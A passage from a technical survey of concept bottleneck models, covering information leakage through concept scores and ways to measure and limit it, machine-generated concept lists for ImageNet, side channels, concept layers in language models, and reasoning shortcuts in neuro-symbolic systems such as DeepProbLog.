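- Passing on raw, unbounded scores instead of probabilities raised that minimum.
- Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.
- Using a weighted sum for a task that needed a more complex rule increased it in seven of nine.

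The last result shows that two of the safety conditions can conflict. A weighted sum is the easiest reasoner for people to read, but if it is too simple for the task, training moves the missing calculation into the perceiver's concept scores, where nobody can read it.

### Many small leaks

On PartImageNet, Alshami and colleagues measured more concept-task leakage in soft models than in hard ones, but they suggest that the soft models' high concept accuracy probably limits the amount. The leakage score examines each concept alone and then takes an average, which helps reconcile limited leakage with 60 points of unexplained accuracy.

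The average concept-task leakage can be close to zero even when the scores together identify the exact class. With 158 equally common classes, the answer has an entropy of 7.3 bits. If each of the 40 scores carries just 0.1 bit more about the class than its true label does, the leakage is 0.1/7.3, or 0.014. But if the scores carry different pieces of information, together they add 4 bits, and choosing among the 14 or so classes within a group takes only 3.8 bits.

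The average can even be exactly zero. For example, one score's decimals might encode whether the background is light or dark, while another's encode the same fact for species A and the reverse for species B. Neither score alone carries any information about the species, and neither predicts the other, so both of Parisini and colleagues' measures detect no leakage. But a reasoner that compares the two scores can still tell A from B every time.

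A joint measure avoids this blind spot. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* asks how much all the predicted concepts together add to what the true concepts already say about the answer:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

To estimate the leakage, the researchers train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. The difference between their losses is the estimate. In the four-species example, the true concept leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the species and adding the score removes it, so the leakage is 1 bit.

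The method depends on how good the two classifiers are. The researchers tested it mainly on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage, and the estimates generally fell as the true level did. Some came out negative, though an amount of information cannot be negative. For PartImageNet, the gap between 12% and 71% remains the clearest evidence of joint leakage.

In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues also varied the weight given to the concepts in training. The leakage score on PartImageNet fell as the weight rose and was lowest at the highest weight they tried. The plain soft model in the table used that weight and still got 71% of the classes right with only 40 numbers.

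They also deleted concepts one by one, starting with those that mattered most for each class. Averaged over the whole process, accuracy was about 6% for the plain soft model and about 50% for the concept embedding model, which has 16 numbers per part. Evidence about the class was apparently spread across the entries for many parts, so deleting the most relevant entries did little damage.

### Remedies and their price

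Hard concepts are the most direct remedy for leakage, but how much accuracy they lose depends on how complete the concept list is. For the birds, where the list was complete, the hard models in CBM-Bench did about as well as an ordinary network. On PartImageNet, they lost nearly all their accuracy. Most of that loss came from the incomplete list, whose effect leakage had hidden in the soft models.

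Rounding does not stop the leakage entirely. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* cites earlier work by Mahinpei and colleagues, who found that hard concepts also leak, though less. A jointly trained model could in principle leak information through its errors. At 98% accuracy, an average photograph has about 0.8 wrong entries among its 40 parts, and training could turn these into a code. A false "boat sail" on a picture of a snake could stand for one species, and a false "bottle mouth" for another. The position of a single error among 40 entries can carry up to 5.3 bits. The hard models' 9% to 10% shows that this did not happen on PartImageNet, but high concept accuracy alone would not have ruled it out.

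A plain hard model also throws away legitimate uncertainty. If a bird's crown is in shadow, a score of 0.6 is more informative than a bare "yes". Several designs try to keep this benefit by drawing many yes-or-no lists that fit the image, running the reasoner on each and averaging the answers. The lists have to be plausible as a whole, since a black crown usually comes with a black throat, and the designs differ in how they ensure this:

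- An autoregressive model fills in the entries one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. This is slow, and correcting a late entry does not directly update the earlier ones.
- A stochastic model describes how all the scores vary together. In the version that does this afresh for every image, 892 concepts require about 400,000 numbers per image, and each correction requires solving an optimization problem.
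- A latent-class model learns a set of typical combinations, called profiles, and estimates how well each one fits the image.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced the last of these in November 2026. Its advantage is that the update after a correction is simple and exact. Suppose there are two equally likely profiles, a dark one in which the crown and throat are each black with probability 0.9, and a pale one in which each is black with probability 0.1. Before any correction, the throat is black with probability 0.5. If a person confirms a black crown, the profile weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability of a black throat rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

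In the paper's bird tests, the latent-class model identified 72.4% of species, compared with 67.5% for a soft model, 67.3% for a plain hard one, 69.2% for the autoregressive model and up to 69.9% for the stochastic ones. After five corrections, the latent-class model reached 96.9%, while the plain hard model reached 76.8%. The bird data suit this method particularly well because a few true entries from a species list nearly identify the species, and the model can fill in the rest.

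None of these designs supplies a missing concept. Three hard models, one autoregressive and two stochastic, scored 9% to 10% on PartImageNet. The latent-class model was not among them, but its reasoner also receives only yes-or-no lists, so there is little reason to expect much more than 12% from it.

Almudévar and colleagues kept continuous scores but tried to remove any information beyond the concepts themselves. During training, their method adds random noise to each score and penalizes its distance from a fixed target, which is +3 if the true concept is "yes" and −3 if it is "no". Because the target depends only on the true concept, a score that varies with anything else is penalized more. This is an *information bottleneck*, a training goal that keeps relevant information and penalizes the rest.

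In CBM-Bench, this model still got 72% of the PartImageNet classes right, so most of the surplus remained. A rough calculation suggests how. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, so a score that departs from its target by d on average can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + d²) bits. For d = 0.5, the limit is 0.16 bits per score and 6.4 bits for all 40, more than the 3.8 needed to tell apart the classes in a group. A penalty on individual scores can therefore look effective while the scores together still leak a lot. A stronger penalty might work better, but it would also push accuracy toward that of the hard models.

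Anyone with a trained model can also test for leakage by rounding its concept scores and feeding them back to its reasoner, which doesn't require estimating information. Rounding doesn't change the answers the model reports, so a large drop in accuracy shows that the reasoner relied on the decimals. Skirzyński and colleagues did this with models that sort drawings of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. On one set of concepts, which software had labeled automatically, a concept bottleneck model was right 71.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 53.6%, close to chance, when the researchers replaced all its concept values with the labels. Replacing the values with the model's own rounded answers caused a similar drop. When they used the concepts that determined a robot's type, the correct values helped more than the rounded ones did.

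A stricter check is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images before training. The labels then carry no information about the answer, so a model that still predicts the answers for new images well must be getting its information some other way. This test shows whether a design can leak, while the rounding test shows how much a particular model depends on leaked information.

### The case for benign leakage

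Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage, arguing that because real concept lists are incomplete, it should be controlled rather than eliminated. The PartImageNet results support this, since few people would use a model whose concept list is so poor that it is right only 10% of the time.

The paper defines the acceptable kind precisely. It splits what the perceiver passes on for each concept i into a part C̄_i, which a correction overwrites, and a residual R_i. Leakage is *benign* under two conditions:

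- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals together contain everything about the answer that is in the image but not in the concepts.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i). What concept i contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction overwrites. The subscript −i stands for all the other concepts.

In the four-species example, a benign model would pass on "striped: yes" and a separate number that distinguishes A from B and C from D, so "striped" could be corrected without changing that number. The scores 0.95 and 0.85 combine the stripe label with the information that distinguishes the species, so correcting a score overwrites both.

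To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training step in which the reasoner receives the true value of every concept and pays a penalty if the final answer is still wrong. The reason it works is short. If the reasoner is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the remaining uncertainty about the answer:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising the second term, which is sufficiency. The derivation only assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that localization follows from the tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions.

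The main experiment used the birds with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model was trained with the extra penalty and passed its reasoner those 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed numbers, which served as a deliberate side channel. It identified 73.3% of species, while an independently trained model without leakage identified 47.6%. The two models were about equally accurate on the concepts, and the leaky model also improved when people supplied correct values. Their reasoners looked similar too. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points.

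This disproves the claim that leakage always spoils corrections, and anyone who only wants a helpful tool should prefer the leaky model.

The same numbers are worrying, however, for an auditor who has to establish what drove a decision. On at least 26 of every 100 photographs, the leaky model was right and the other model was wrong, so more than a third of the leaky model's correct answers may depend on information that no entry's label describes. Yet its largest weights look almost the same as those of a model that uses only the concepts, so an auditor who inspected them could not tell that so much of the accuracy came from elsewhere.

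Another experiment in the paper weakens the case for treating a good response to corrections as evidence of readable reasoning. Espinosa Zarlenga applied the penalty to an ordinary network that had no bottleneck and no part trained to report concepts, and it also learned to respond well to corrections. Such a response shows that a person can influence a decision through the concepts, but not that the model would have based its decision on them without the correction.

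Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage has no advantage in explaining its predictions, because it can't explain them fully either. This conflates why an answer is correct with why the model gave it. An incomplete list lacks some of the facts needed to explain why the correct answer is correct. But if nothing leaks, the list contains everything the reasoner used, so it can still provide the explanation an auditor needs, which is why the model gave its answer, right or wrong.

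Espinosa Zarlenga leaves aside some safety concerns, and the most important one here is the use of shortcuts. A shortcut is a pattern that happens to predict the answer in the training data, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Leaving shortcuts aside is a fair way to limit a paper about concept-based models, but the two-part design exists to let people notice such patterns, and a leaky model loses that protection. If the mark influences the answer through the decimals of the "bone spurs" score, it has no separate entry that someone could question or correct.

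Leaked information may also fail to help when conditions change. In the robot tests, Skirzyński and colleagues left some foot shapes out of training and out of the concept list, and 40% of the test robots had one of them. The numbers inside a concept embedding model still contained the missing information, since a probe trained on robots with the new feet could tell whether they were pointed or flat with 99% accuracy. But probes trained on the familiar robots were only 30% to 90% accurate, and the model made little use of the information. Even with perfect corrections, none of the four designs outperformed an ordinary network.

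The idea of benign leakage is still useful to an auditor if the extra information is stored separately from the named concepts. If 500 unnamed numbers hold it, an auditor can set them to their average values, run the reasoner again and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the named concepts were enough for that decision; otherwise, they don't fully explain it. The soft models on PartImageNet can't be tested this way, because the same 40 numbers carry both the parts and the extra information.

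## ImageNet and language models: the accuracy cost when machines write the concept list

A longer concept list would have helped with the animal photographs, where 40 part names could not separate 158 classes. But every new concept needs labels. ImageNet, the standard collection for testing image recognition, has 1,000 classes and more than 1.2 million training photographs. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that uses 4,751 concepts for ImageNet. Labeling every photograph for every concept would take about 5.7 billion judgments, or 180 years at one per second nonstop. People cannot do that much labeling, so researchers at this scale let machines write the list and supply the labels.

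### From class names to concept scores

Three systems from 2023 established the usual approach: the post-hoc concept bottleneck model, the label-free concept bottleneck model and LaBo, short for "language in a bottle". Each starts with a backbone, an already trained network that turns an image into a list of several hundred or more numbers, called the image's embedding. Three steps typically follow.

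1. A language model receives the name of a class and lists its visual features. For "tabby cat" these might include "whiskers" and "striped fur". Software deletes near-duplicates and phrases that contain the class name.
2. A vision-language model scores how well each phrase fits each image. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that matching pairs get similar embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
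3. A linear layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class, and the class with the highest sum wins. Training usually penalizes the weights so that most of them become zero.

The systems differ in some details. The post-hoc model took its phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. The label-free model has an extra layer trained to reproduce CLIP's scores from a different backbone's embeddings.

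Without human labels, mistakes in the list or the scores can easily go unnoticed. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" among the label-free model's supposedly visual concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* adds that the scores are only as reliable as CLIP, which may not reflect what an individual image contains. Correcting a score is also awkward because no particular value means "yes", as was the case with the raw scores of the first bird models.

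### Why nonsense words work almost as well

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained models of this kind on 100 ImageNet classes with two absurd concept lists. One list contained random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and the other contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. With either list, the model got more than 85% of the photographs right.

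The explanation is simple algebra. The concept layer computes weighted sums of the embedding, the reasoner computes weighted sums of those, and the result is just another weighted sum of the embedding. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the best direct classifier reports a cat whenever 3z₁ + z₂ is positive. Take two words from the Roman-law list and give them these scores:

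- "record" = z₁ + z₂
- "handle" = z₁ − z₂

The reasoner can then compute 2 × "record" + "handle", which equals 3z₁ + z₂. It makes the same decisions as the direct classifier, but its explanation attributes them to "record" and "handle".

A classifier that works directly on the embedding in this way is a linear probe. It is also the fairest comparison for a concept bottleneck model, since both use the same backbone. Srivastava and colleagues proved how closely a random concept layer can imitate one. For an embedding of d numbers, k random weighted sums and a probe with weights w, the expected squared error is at most

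E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. The bound falls steadily as k grows and reaches zero when there are as many random concepts as embedding dimensions. A common version of CLIP has 512-dimensional embeddings, so a list of 1,000 phrases for ImageNet is well past that point.

Easy tasks need far fewer phrases. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) used random dictionary phrases to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes. The model was 90% accurate with 64 phrases and 92.6% accurate with 512, compared with about 94.6% for a linear probe.

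Tapli and colleagues propose splitting the concept layer in two and setting all negative values between the halves to zero, so that the layers no longer collapse into a single weighted sum. After this change, replacing relevant concepts with random words lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from about 85% to about 60%. That is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes.

They also suggest checking a list before training by taking an image's 100 highest concept scores, turning them into proportions and computing their entropy. The entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches 4.61 if all 100 scores are equal. On the ImageNet photographs, random strings scored 4.57, Roman law 4.50 and a list written by the language model GPT-3 3.66, which is equivalent to an even spread over 39 concepts. The check works less well for birds, where the human-made attributes scored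 4.31 and Roman law 4.49.

### Accuracy at a fixed number of concepts

Because enough random concepts can imitate a linear probe, high accuracy says little about a concept list unless competing models use equally few entries. Srivastava and colleagues therefore defined the *number of effective concepts*, the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for a class:

NEC = (1/C) Σ_i Σ_j 1[W_ij ≠ 0]

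C is the number of classes, W_ij is the weight of concept j for class i, and the bracket equals 1 when that weight isn't zero. They recommend comparing models at a value of 5, which they consider low enough for a person to check easily.

Their own model, VLG-CBM, replaces CLIP's scores with labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a given phrase. Phrases that never produce a confident box are removed from the list. The table shows ImageNet results from Wang and Paschke, who used CLIP as the backbone, and from Srivastava and colleagues, who used ResNet-50, a standard image network.

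| Backbone | Model | Concepts per class | Classes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Linear probe | – | 73.0% |
| CLIP | Random phrases | 854 | 72.8% |
| CLIP | LaBo | 868 | 72.9% |
| CLIP | Concept Flow Model | 339 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Random directions | 5 | 41.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Label-free | 5 | 60.3% |
| ResNet-50 | VLG-CBM | 5 | 73.2% |

With hundreds of concepts per class, models lose almost no accuracy, but meaningful concepts also lose almost all their advantage over random ones. A standard ResNet-50 without a concept layer gets about 76% of ImageNet right. With five concepts per class, VLG-CBM scores about 3 points lower and the label-free model about 16 points lower. The label-free model's reported accuracy without the five-concept limit was 72%, so much of its accuracy depended on having more concepts per class.

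The 3-point figure is probably too favorable. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, point out that VLG-CBM's labels leak the class. The detector searches each training photograph only for the concepts listed for its true class. If "ringed tail" is listed for raccoons but not for lemurs, a lemur with a ringed tail is labeled "no" for that concept. The concept layer then learns something closer to "ringed tail on a raccoon", much as the bird models learned species lists. De Santis and colleagues conclude that the best earlier models fall well short of ordinary networks once researchers control for leakage.

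A limit of five per species doesn't remove the problem either. On the bird photographs, with a backbone already trained to recognize those species, a model using five random directions per species was 68.9% accurate, compared with 53.5% for the label-free model and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. Training could choose the most useful of 512 random directions for each species, and many directions in such a backbone probably carry information about species.

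The limit does make explanations more faithful to the model's decisions. Many systems show users the five most important concepts behind a decision, even if the decision used hundreds. Srivastava and colleagues tested several bird models by deleting all but the five largest weights per class. This changed the answer for 49% of photographs with the label-free model and 81% with LaBo, but only 0.12% with VLG-CBM, which already averaged five weights per class. For the first two models, a list of five concepts often left out concepts that affected the answer.

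### A tree of smaller decisions

Wang and Paschke tried to make random concepts less useful by changing the reasoner. Their Concept Flow Model sorts an image down a tree, perhaps first into animals or vehicles and then into narrower groups. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts. In their example, an ordinary concept bottleneck model identified a cat partly from "vehicle body paint" and "side doors". In the tree, those concepts belong to the vehicle branch, so they don't help to tell a cat from a dog.

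Their main proposition compares how many meaningless concepts a flat list and a tree need to work. If a linear probe can separate the classes, so can a flat list of random concepts, once it has about as many concepts as the embedding has dimensions. In a tree, each branching point solves a different problem and needs its own set of about that many random concepts. A tree with five branching points would therefore need roughly five times as many as a flat list.

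The experiments partly support this claim. With 64 random phrases on CIFAR-10, the tree was 76% accurate, compared with 90% for the flat model. With 512 phrases, the tree reached 90%, although each of its four branching points had far fewer phrases than the 512 numbers in the embedding. On ImageNet, a tree with random phrases was 69.6% accurate, only about 3 points below the tree with meaningful phrases. For the flat models, the difference was at most 0.3 points.

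The tree doesn't ensure that its concepts match what an image shows. For a photograph of the "clean and jerk", a weightlifting movement, the concepts at the first branching point included "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the word "clean" in the class name was responsible.

### Machine labels compared with human ones

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested whether large pretrained models can replace human annotators. They used three collections that humans had already labeled with concepts: computer-drawn scenes with 42 concepts, celebrity faces with 39, and the bird photographs with 112. All models had to use the same concepts as the human annotators, so the comparison covered labeling but not the choice of concepts.

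Debole and colleagues first measured how accurate the machines' labels were. Precision is the share of a machine's "yes" labels that are right, and recall is the share of true "yes" labels that it finds. On the birds, Grounding DINO reached 97% precision and 90% recall. On the faces, the best annotator was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On the drawn scenes, CLIP reached only 32% precision and 30% recall, even though the concepts were simple colors, shapes and positions. They suspect that the artificial pictures differed too much from the models' training data.

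They then trained concept bottleneck models on human or machine supervision. The table gives each model's score for its final answers, followed by its score for its concepts, both with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Drawn scenes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

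The task for the drawn scenes was to say whether a red pill was present, which should require recognizing red things and pills. The label-free model answered almost perfectly even though its concepts were very poor. On the faces, where the task was to predict gender, both machine-labeled models gave better answers than the human-labeled one. Their concepts were much worse, but a developer who looked only at the final answers would have preferred them.

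These results may not apply to machine labeling in general, for two reasons. Using a fixed vocabulary lowered answer accuracy on the bird images, because the original systems had used far longer lists, some with up to ten thousand concepts. Debole and colleagues also acknowledge that larger vision-language models might label images better, though they would need more computing power. Even with better annotators, researchers would still need a human-labeled sample, because they can't judge the quality of the labels from answer accuracy.

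### Concepts taken from the network itself

A language model that lists the features of a tabby cat has no information about which features the backbone can detect. De Santis and colleagues therefore start with what the backbone has already learned. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites an embedding a as a longer list h with mostly zero entries and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. Training minimizes

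‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where â is the rebuilt embedding. The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding and the second keeps most entries at zero, which tends to give each remaining entry a single recognizable meaning.

GPT-4.1, a model that handles both text and images, names each entry. It receives ten images that strongly activate the entry and ten that don't, then proposes a short description. De Santis and colleagues treat this name as only a hypothesis about the entry. They have GPT-4.1 label about 1,000 images per concept for whether the named feature is present, and they train a new concept layer on those labels. With the same number of contributing concepts, their models were more accurate than earlier ones across several datasets.

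The second round of labeling is a sensible safeguard, but it isn't independent of the first. GPT-4.1 receives both the entry's name and the 25 images that activate the entry most. If those images share a feature that the name doesn't mention, the labels may reflect that feature instead of the named concept. In separate tests, Alshami and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders discovered more coherent concepts than other methods that work without concept labels.

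Other 2026 papers report that fairly short lists are enough. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), average accuracy on three smaller datasets nearly stopped rising at 300 concepts. For ImageNet, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* found that accuracy rose substantially between 500 and 2,000 concepts and little after that. Such a plateau doesn't show that the concept names are meaningful, because accuracy also levelled off with Wang and Paschke's random phrases.

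The model in *AnyBottle* (2026) matches the accuracy of an ordinary network on most of six smaller datasets and comes within two percentage points on the others. On three of the six, including a ten-class selection from ImageNet, it reaches 90% of its full accuracy with 27 or fewer concepts. These results are encouraging for narrow tasks, but distinguishing ten kinds of object takes much less information than distinguishing a thousand.

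*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses no concept list. A large multimodal model describes each image in ordinary sentences, and a text classifier sees only the description. The paper calls this design free of leakage by construction. The classifier has no access to the image and learns from captions that already exist, so training puts little pressure on the two parts to develop a secret code. But a caption can still carry extra information. Fifty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can hold up to 664 bits, while choosing among 1,000 classes takes only about 10. The captioner could also list features typical of the animal, whether or not the image shows them, as the bird models did.

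### Buying accuracy with a side channel

Builders can add a side channel to compensate for a concept list that will never be complete. The simplest is a residual connection, in which a second part of the model, without named concepts, adds to or subtracts from each answer's score. Suppose the concepts give "cat" 1.2 points and "dog" 0.9, and the unnamed part subtracts 0.5 from "cat". The model answers "dog", even though the concepts it can display favor "cat" overall. Correcting a concept may also fail to change the answer if the unnamed part outweighs the correction.

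In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) separate two things people may mean by a readable model: that its calculation is simple enough to follow, and that all the information going into the calculation has a meaning people know. A model can have the first property without the second. For example, if a single unnamed neuron already encodes the answer and the final layer copies it, anyone can follow the calculation but learn nothing about the reasons for the answer.

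Side channels can also look harmless. The Concept Memory Reasoner, for example, makes each decision by applying one logic rule to the concepts, from a set that people can read. But an opaque network chooses the rule. An auditor could approve every rule and still not know why the model used a lenient one in a particular case.

An auditor can test a side channel the same way as separately stored leakage, by running the model with and without the unnamed information. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the two answers agree. With 1,000 test images, the inequality they cite puts the true score within 4.3 points of the measured one with 95% confidence, although their worked example gives 2 points. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs made them rely more on the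 concepts and respond better to corrections.

Because the score is an average, a model that scores 99% may still use its side channel to decide the answer in one case out of a hundred. Those could be the unusual cases that a safety inspector cares about most, but the inspector can find them by comparing the two runs.

A model can need the side channel even when its concept list is complete. For example, suppose an alarm should sound only when exactly one of two doors is open. The states of the doors determine the answer, but no single weighted sum with a threshold can compute it, because opening the second door has to turn the alarm off again. Debot and Marra use the same logical function to show that a model with a linear reasoner must send the answer through the side channel. A short logic rule would solve the problem and remain readable.

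Tapli and colleagues used distillation rather than side channels. They trained their concept bottleneck model to imitate the outputs of a linear probe on the same backbone, which raised its accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes from 82.3% to 85.5%. The probe's accuracy was 91.3%.

### Concept layers inside language models

The same designs work for text. To judge a restaurant review, a model might first score concepts such as "overpriced" and "amazing flavors" and then add up the scores. An early version, the Text Bottleneck Model, used GPT-4 to label the concepts and a linear predictor trained on those labels. It needed several GPT-4 queries for every text, so the experiments used only 250 samples from each dataset.

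*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) builds the concept layer into the language model, so GPT-4 no longer has to label each text. The method, CB-LLM, can handle classification datasets with more than 500,000 texts and also works for models that write text. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that CB-LLMs still depend on an outside language model to write the concept list, must be built for a particular task, and place the bottleneck at the last layer.

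The last objection matters most for safety because it concerns hidden reasoning in the perceiver. Deciding whether a review is sarcastic or a contract clause is unfair takes reasoning as well as perception. If the bottleneck is at the last layer, the model does all of that reasoning before it reaches the first named concept.

The list's incompleteness is a much bigger problem for models that write text. A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands, and a list of topics and tones cannot determine whether the next word should be "Tuesday" or "Thursday". Fluent models therefore also need some unnamed features, including Steerling-8B, an interpretable language model with eight billion weights that Guide Labs released in 2026. How much this weakens an audit depends on what the unnamed features control. An auditor loses little if they control grammar and spelling, but if they determine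 which of two drugs the text recommends, the concept scores don't explain the part of the answer that matters.

### When readable models cost nothing

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in an influential 2019 paper that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict, and that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. Her case is strongest for structured data, such as a table of ages, laboratory results and past convictions. The columns already have names, so the system doesn't need an opaque perception component, and a short list of rules or a small weighted sum often predicts about as well as a neural network.

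Images lack such columns. Knab and colleagues write that full interpretability is often impractical for images and that fully readable models are commonly less accurate. A concept bottleneck model is a compromise, and how much accuracy it loses depends on the task. It lost none on the knee X-rays, for which radiologists had already worked out which signs determine the grade. On CIFAR-10, Wang and Paschke's tree was 3 points less accurate than a linear probe and used about seven concepts per class.

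The loss of accuracy was larger for actions and places. On still frames from videos of 101 human actions, the probe got 95.0% right, while both the tree and LaBo got 84.6% with a total of 202 concepts. On Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene, Tapli and colleagues measured 47.3% for the probe and 35.4% for the distilled concept model. This is probably because an action or a place depends on how people and objects relate to each other, which a list of visible features captures poorly.

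The gap is smaller with stronger backbones. With the best of four backbones, Tapli and colleagues' concept model reached 96.1% accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes, half a percentage point below the probe. But they did not fix the number of concepts per class for this comparison, and they caution that models distilled from a probe still need to be tested for leakage.

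## Digit sums and stop decisions: right answers from misread symbols

Nearly all the models discussed so far learned their concepts from labels supplied by people, species lists or other networks. Many neuro-symbolic systems do without concept labels. Engineers write the reasoner in advance as a logic program, and the perceiver learns only from the right final answers, which are often easy to collect. A car's log shows when the driver stopped, but someone would have to go through the video to mark every pedestrian and red light. The rules are supposed to make up for the missing labels, and for some tasks they provably do. For other tasks, training can produce a system that gives right answers and follows its rules exactly, even though its symbols mean the wrong things.

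### How DeepProbLog learns digits from sums

The standard demonstration uses MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. Each training example gives two images and their sum, such as images of a 3 and a 2 with the number 5, but doesn't label the individual digits. The program contains the rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits, and training never changes this rule.

DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a programming language that connects neural networks to a probabilistic form of the logic language Prolog. For each image, the perceiver outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. The program then adds up the probabilities of all the digit combinations that lead to a given answer. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of this field, give the formula, here without a normalizing constant:

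p(y | x; K) = Σ_c 1[(c, y) ⊨ K] · p(c | x)

K stands for the rules and c for one complete set of concept values. The bracket equals 1 if c and the answer y together satisfy the rules, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the right sum is 5 and the half-trained perceiver gives these probabilities:

- first image: 2 with probability 0.5, 3 with 0.3, 7 with 0.2
- second image: 2 with probability 0.6, 3 with 0.4

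Two combinations add up to 5. The pair 2 and 3 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the pair 3 and 2 has 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the program gives the sum 5 a probability of 0.38. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability. For the first image, the digit 2 accounts for 0.20/0.38, or 53%, of the successful combinations and the digit 3 for 47%. The digit 7 accounts for none, because no digit added to 7 gives 5. Training pushes each digit's score up or down in proportion to this share minus the digit's current probability, which is +0.03 for the 2, +0.17 for the 3 and −0.20 for the 7. This example therefore lowers the score for 7, but other pairs are needed to determine whether the image shows a 2 or a 3.

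Two digits allow only 100 combinations, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. DeepProbLog avoids listing them all by compiling the rules into a circuit that reuses shared parts of the calculation.

Under the rules, an answer that contradicts the reported concepts has probability zero. Some related systems lack this guarantee. The semantic loss, for example, uses the rules only as a penalty during training, and a network then gives the answers directly. A fixed program also can't learn to decode extra information from the decimals of a concept score, which was the main route for leakage in the animal models. But the perceiver can still fit the answers by changing what the symbols stand for.

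### Relabelings that leave every answer unchanged

Let g be the true concept values in a scene and β the function that the rules define from concept values to answers. Let α describe what the perceiver does, so that α(g) is what it reports when the truth is g. A *reasoning shortcut* is an α that differs from the truth somewhere but satisfies

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The misreading and the true reading give the same answers, so their training loss is the same, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't change that. Marconato and colleagues stress that this can happen even with perfect data and correct, complete rules. Switching to another kind of neuro-symbolic system doesn't help, because any system that applies the same rules to definite concept values allows the same relabelings.

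Whether correct digit sums guarantee correct readings of the digits depends on the training examples. With only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 to learn from, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would compute 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers would be right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every wrong reading of these digits. Twice the number the network assigns to the image of a 5 must be 10, so that number must be 5. The other sums then fix the readings of 4, 3 and 2. If training includes every pair of digits, it includes d + d for each digit d, so the network's reading α(d) must satisfy 2α(d) = 2d, which means α(d) = d.

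The argument requires one network to process each image separately. A network that took in both images at once could report the two digits in the wrong order and still get every sum right. The guarantee also weakens when the sums are only nearly perfect. Marconato and colleagues cite a bound by Wang and colleagues under which the share of misread digits shrinks with the square root of the share of wrong sums. If one sum in a hundred is wrong, about one digit in ten could be misread. This is because only a pair showing the same digit twice is sure to expose a misreading of that digit, and a digit that makes up 10% of the images appears twice in only 1% of random pairs.

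Now suppose the images show only 0 or 1, and the answer is whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always answers correctly, since flipping both digits never changes whether they match. Doubles don't help here because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1. If the network processes each image separately, this swap is the only shortcut. If it processes both together, 16 relabelings of the pairs preserve every answer, and 15 of them misread at least one digit.

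The driving example uses the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, otherwise go". The table lists what the perceiver can report in each kind of scene without changing the action.

| True scene | Reports that give the right action |
|---|---|
| Neither | neither |
| Red light only | red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Pedestrian only | red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
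| Red light and pedestrian | red light only, pedestrian only, or both |

The choices are independent, so there are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint relabelings. All of them make the car stop and go at the right times, but 26 label the concepts incorrectly. One of these swaps the two concepts, and another reports a red light whenever the car should stop and never reports a pedestrian.

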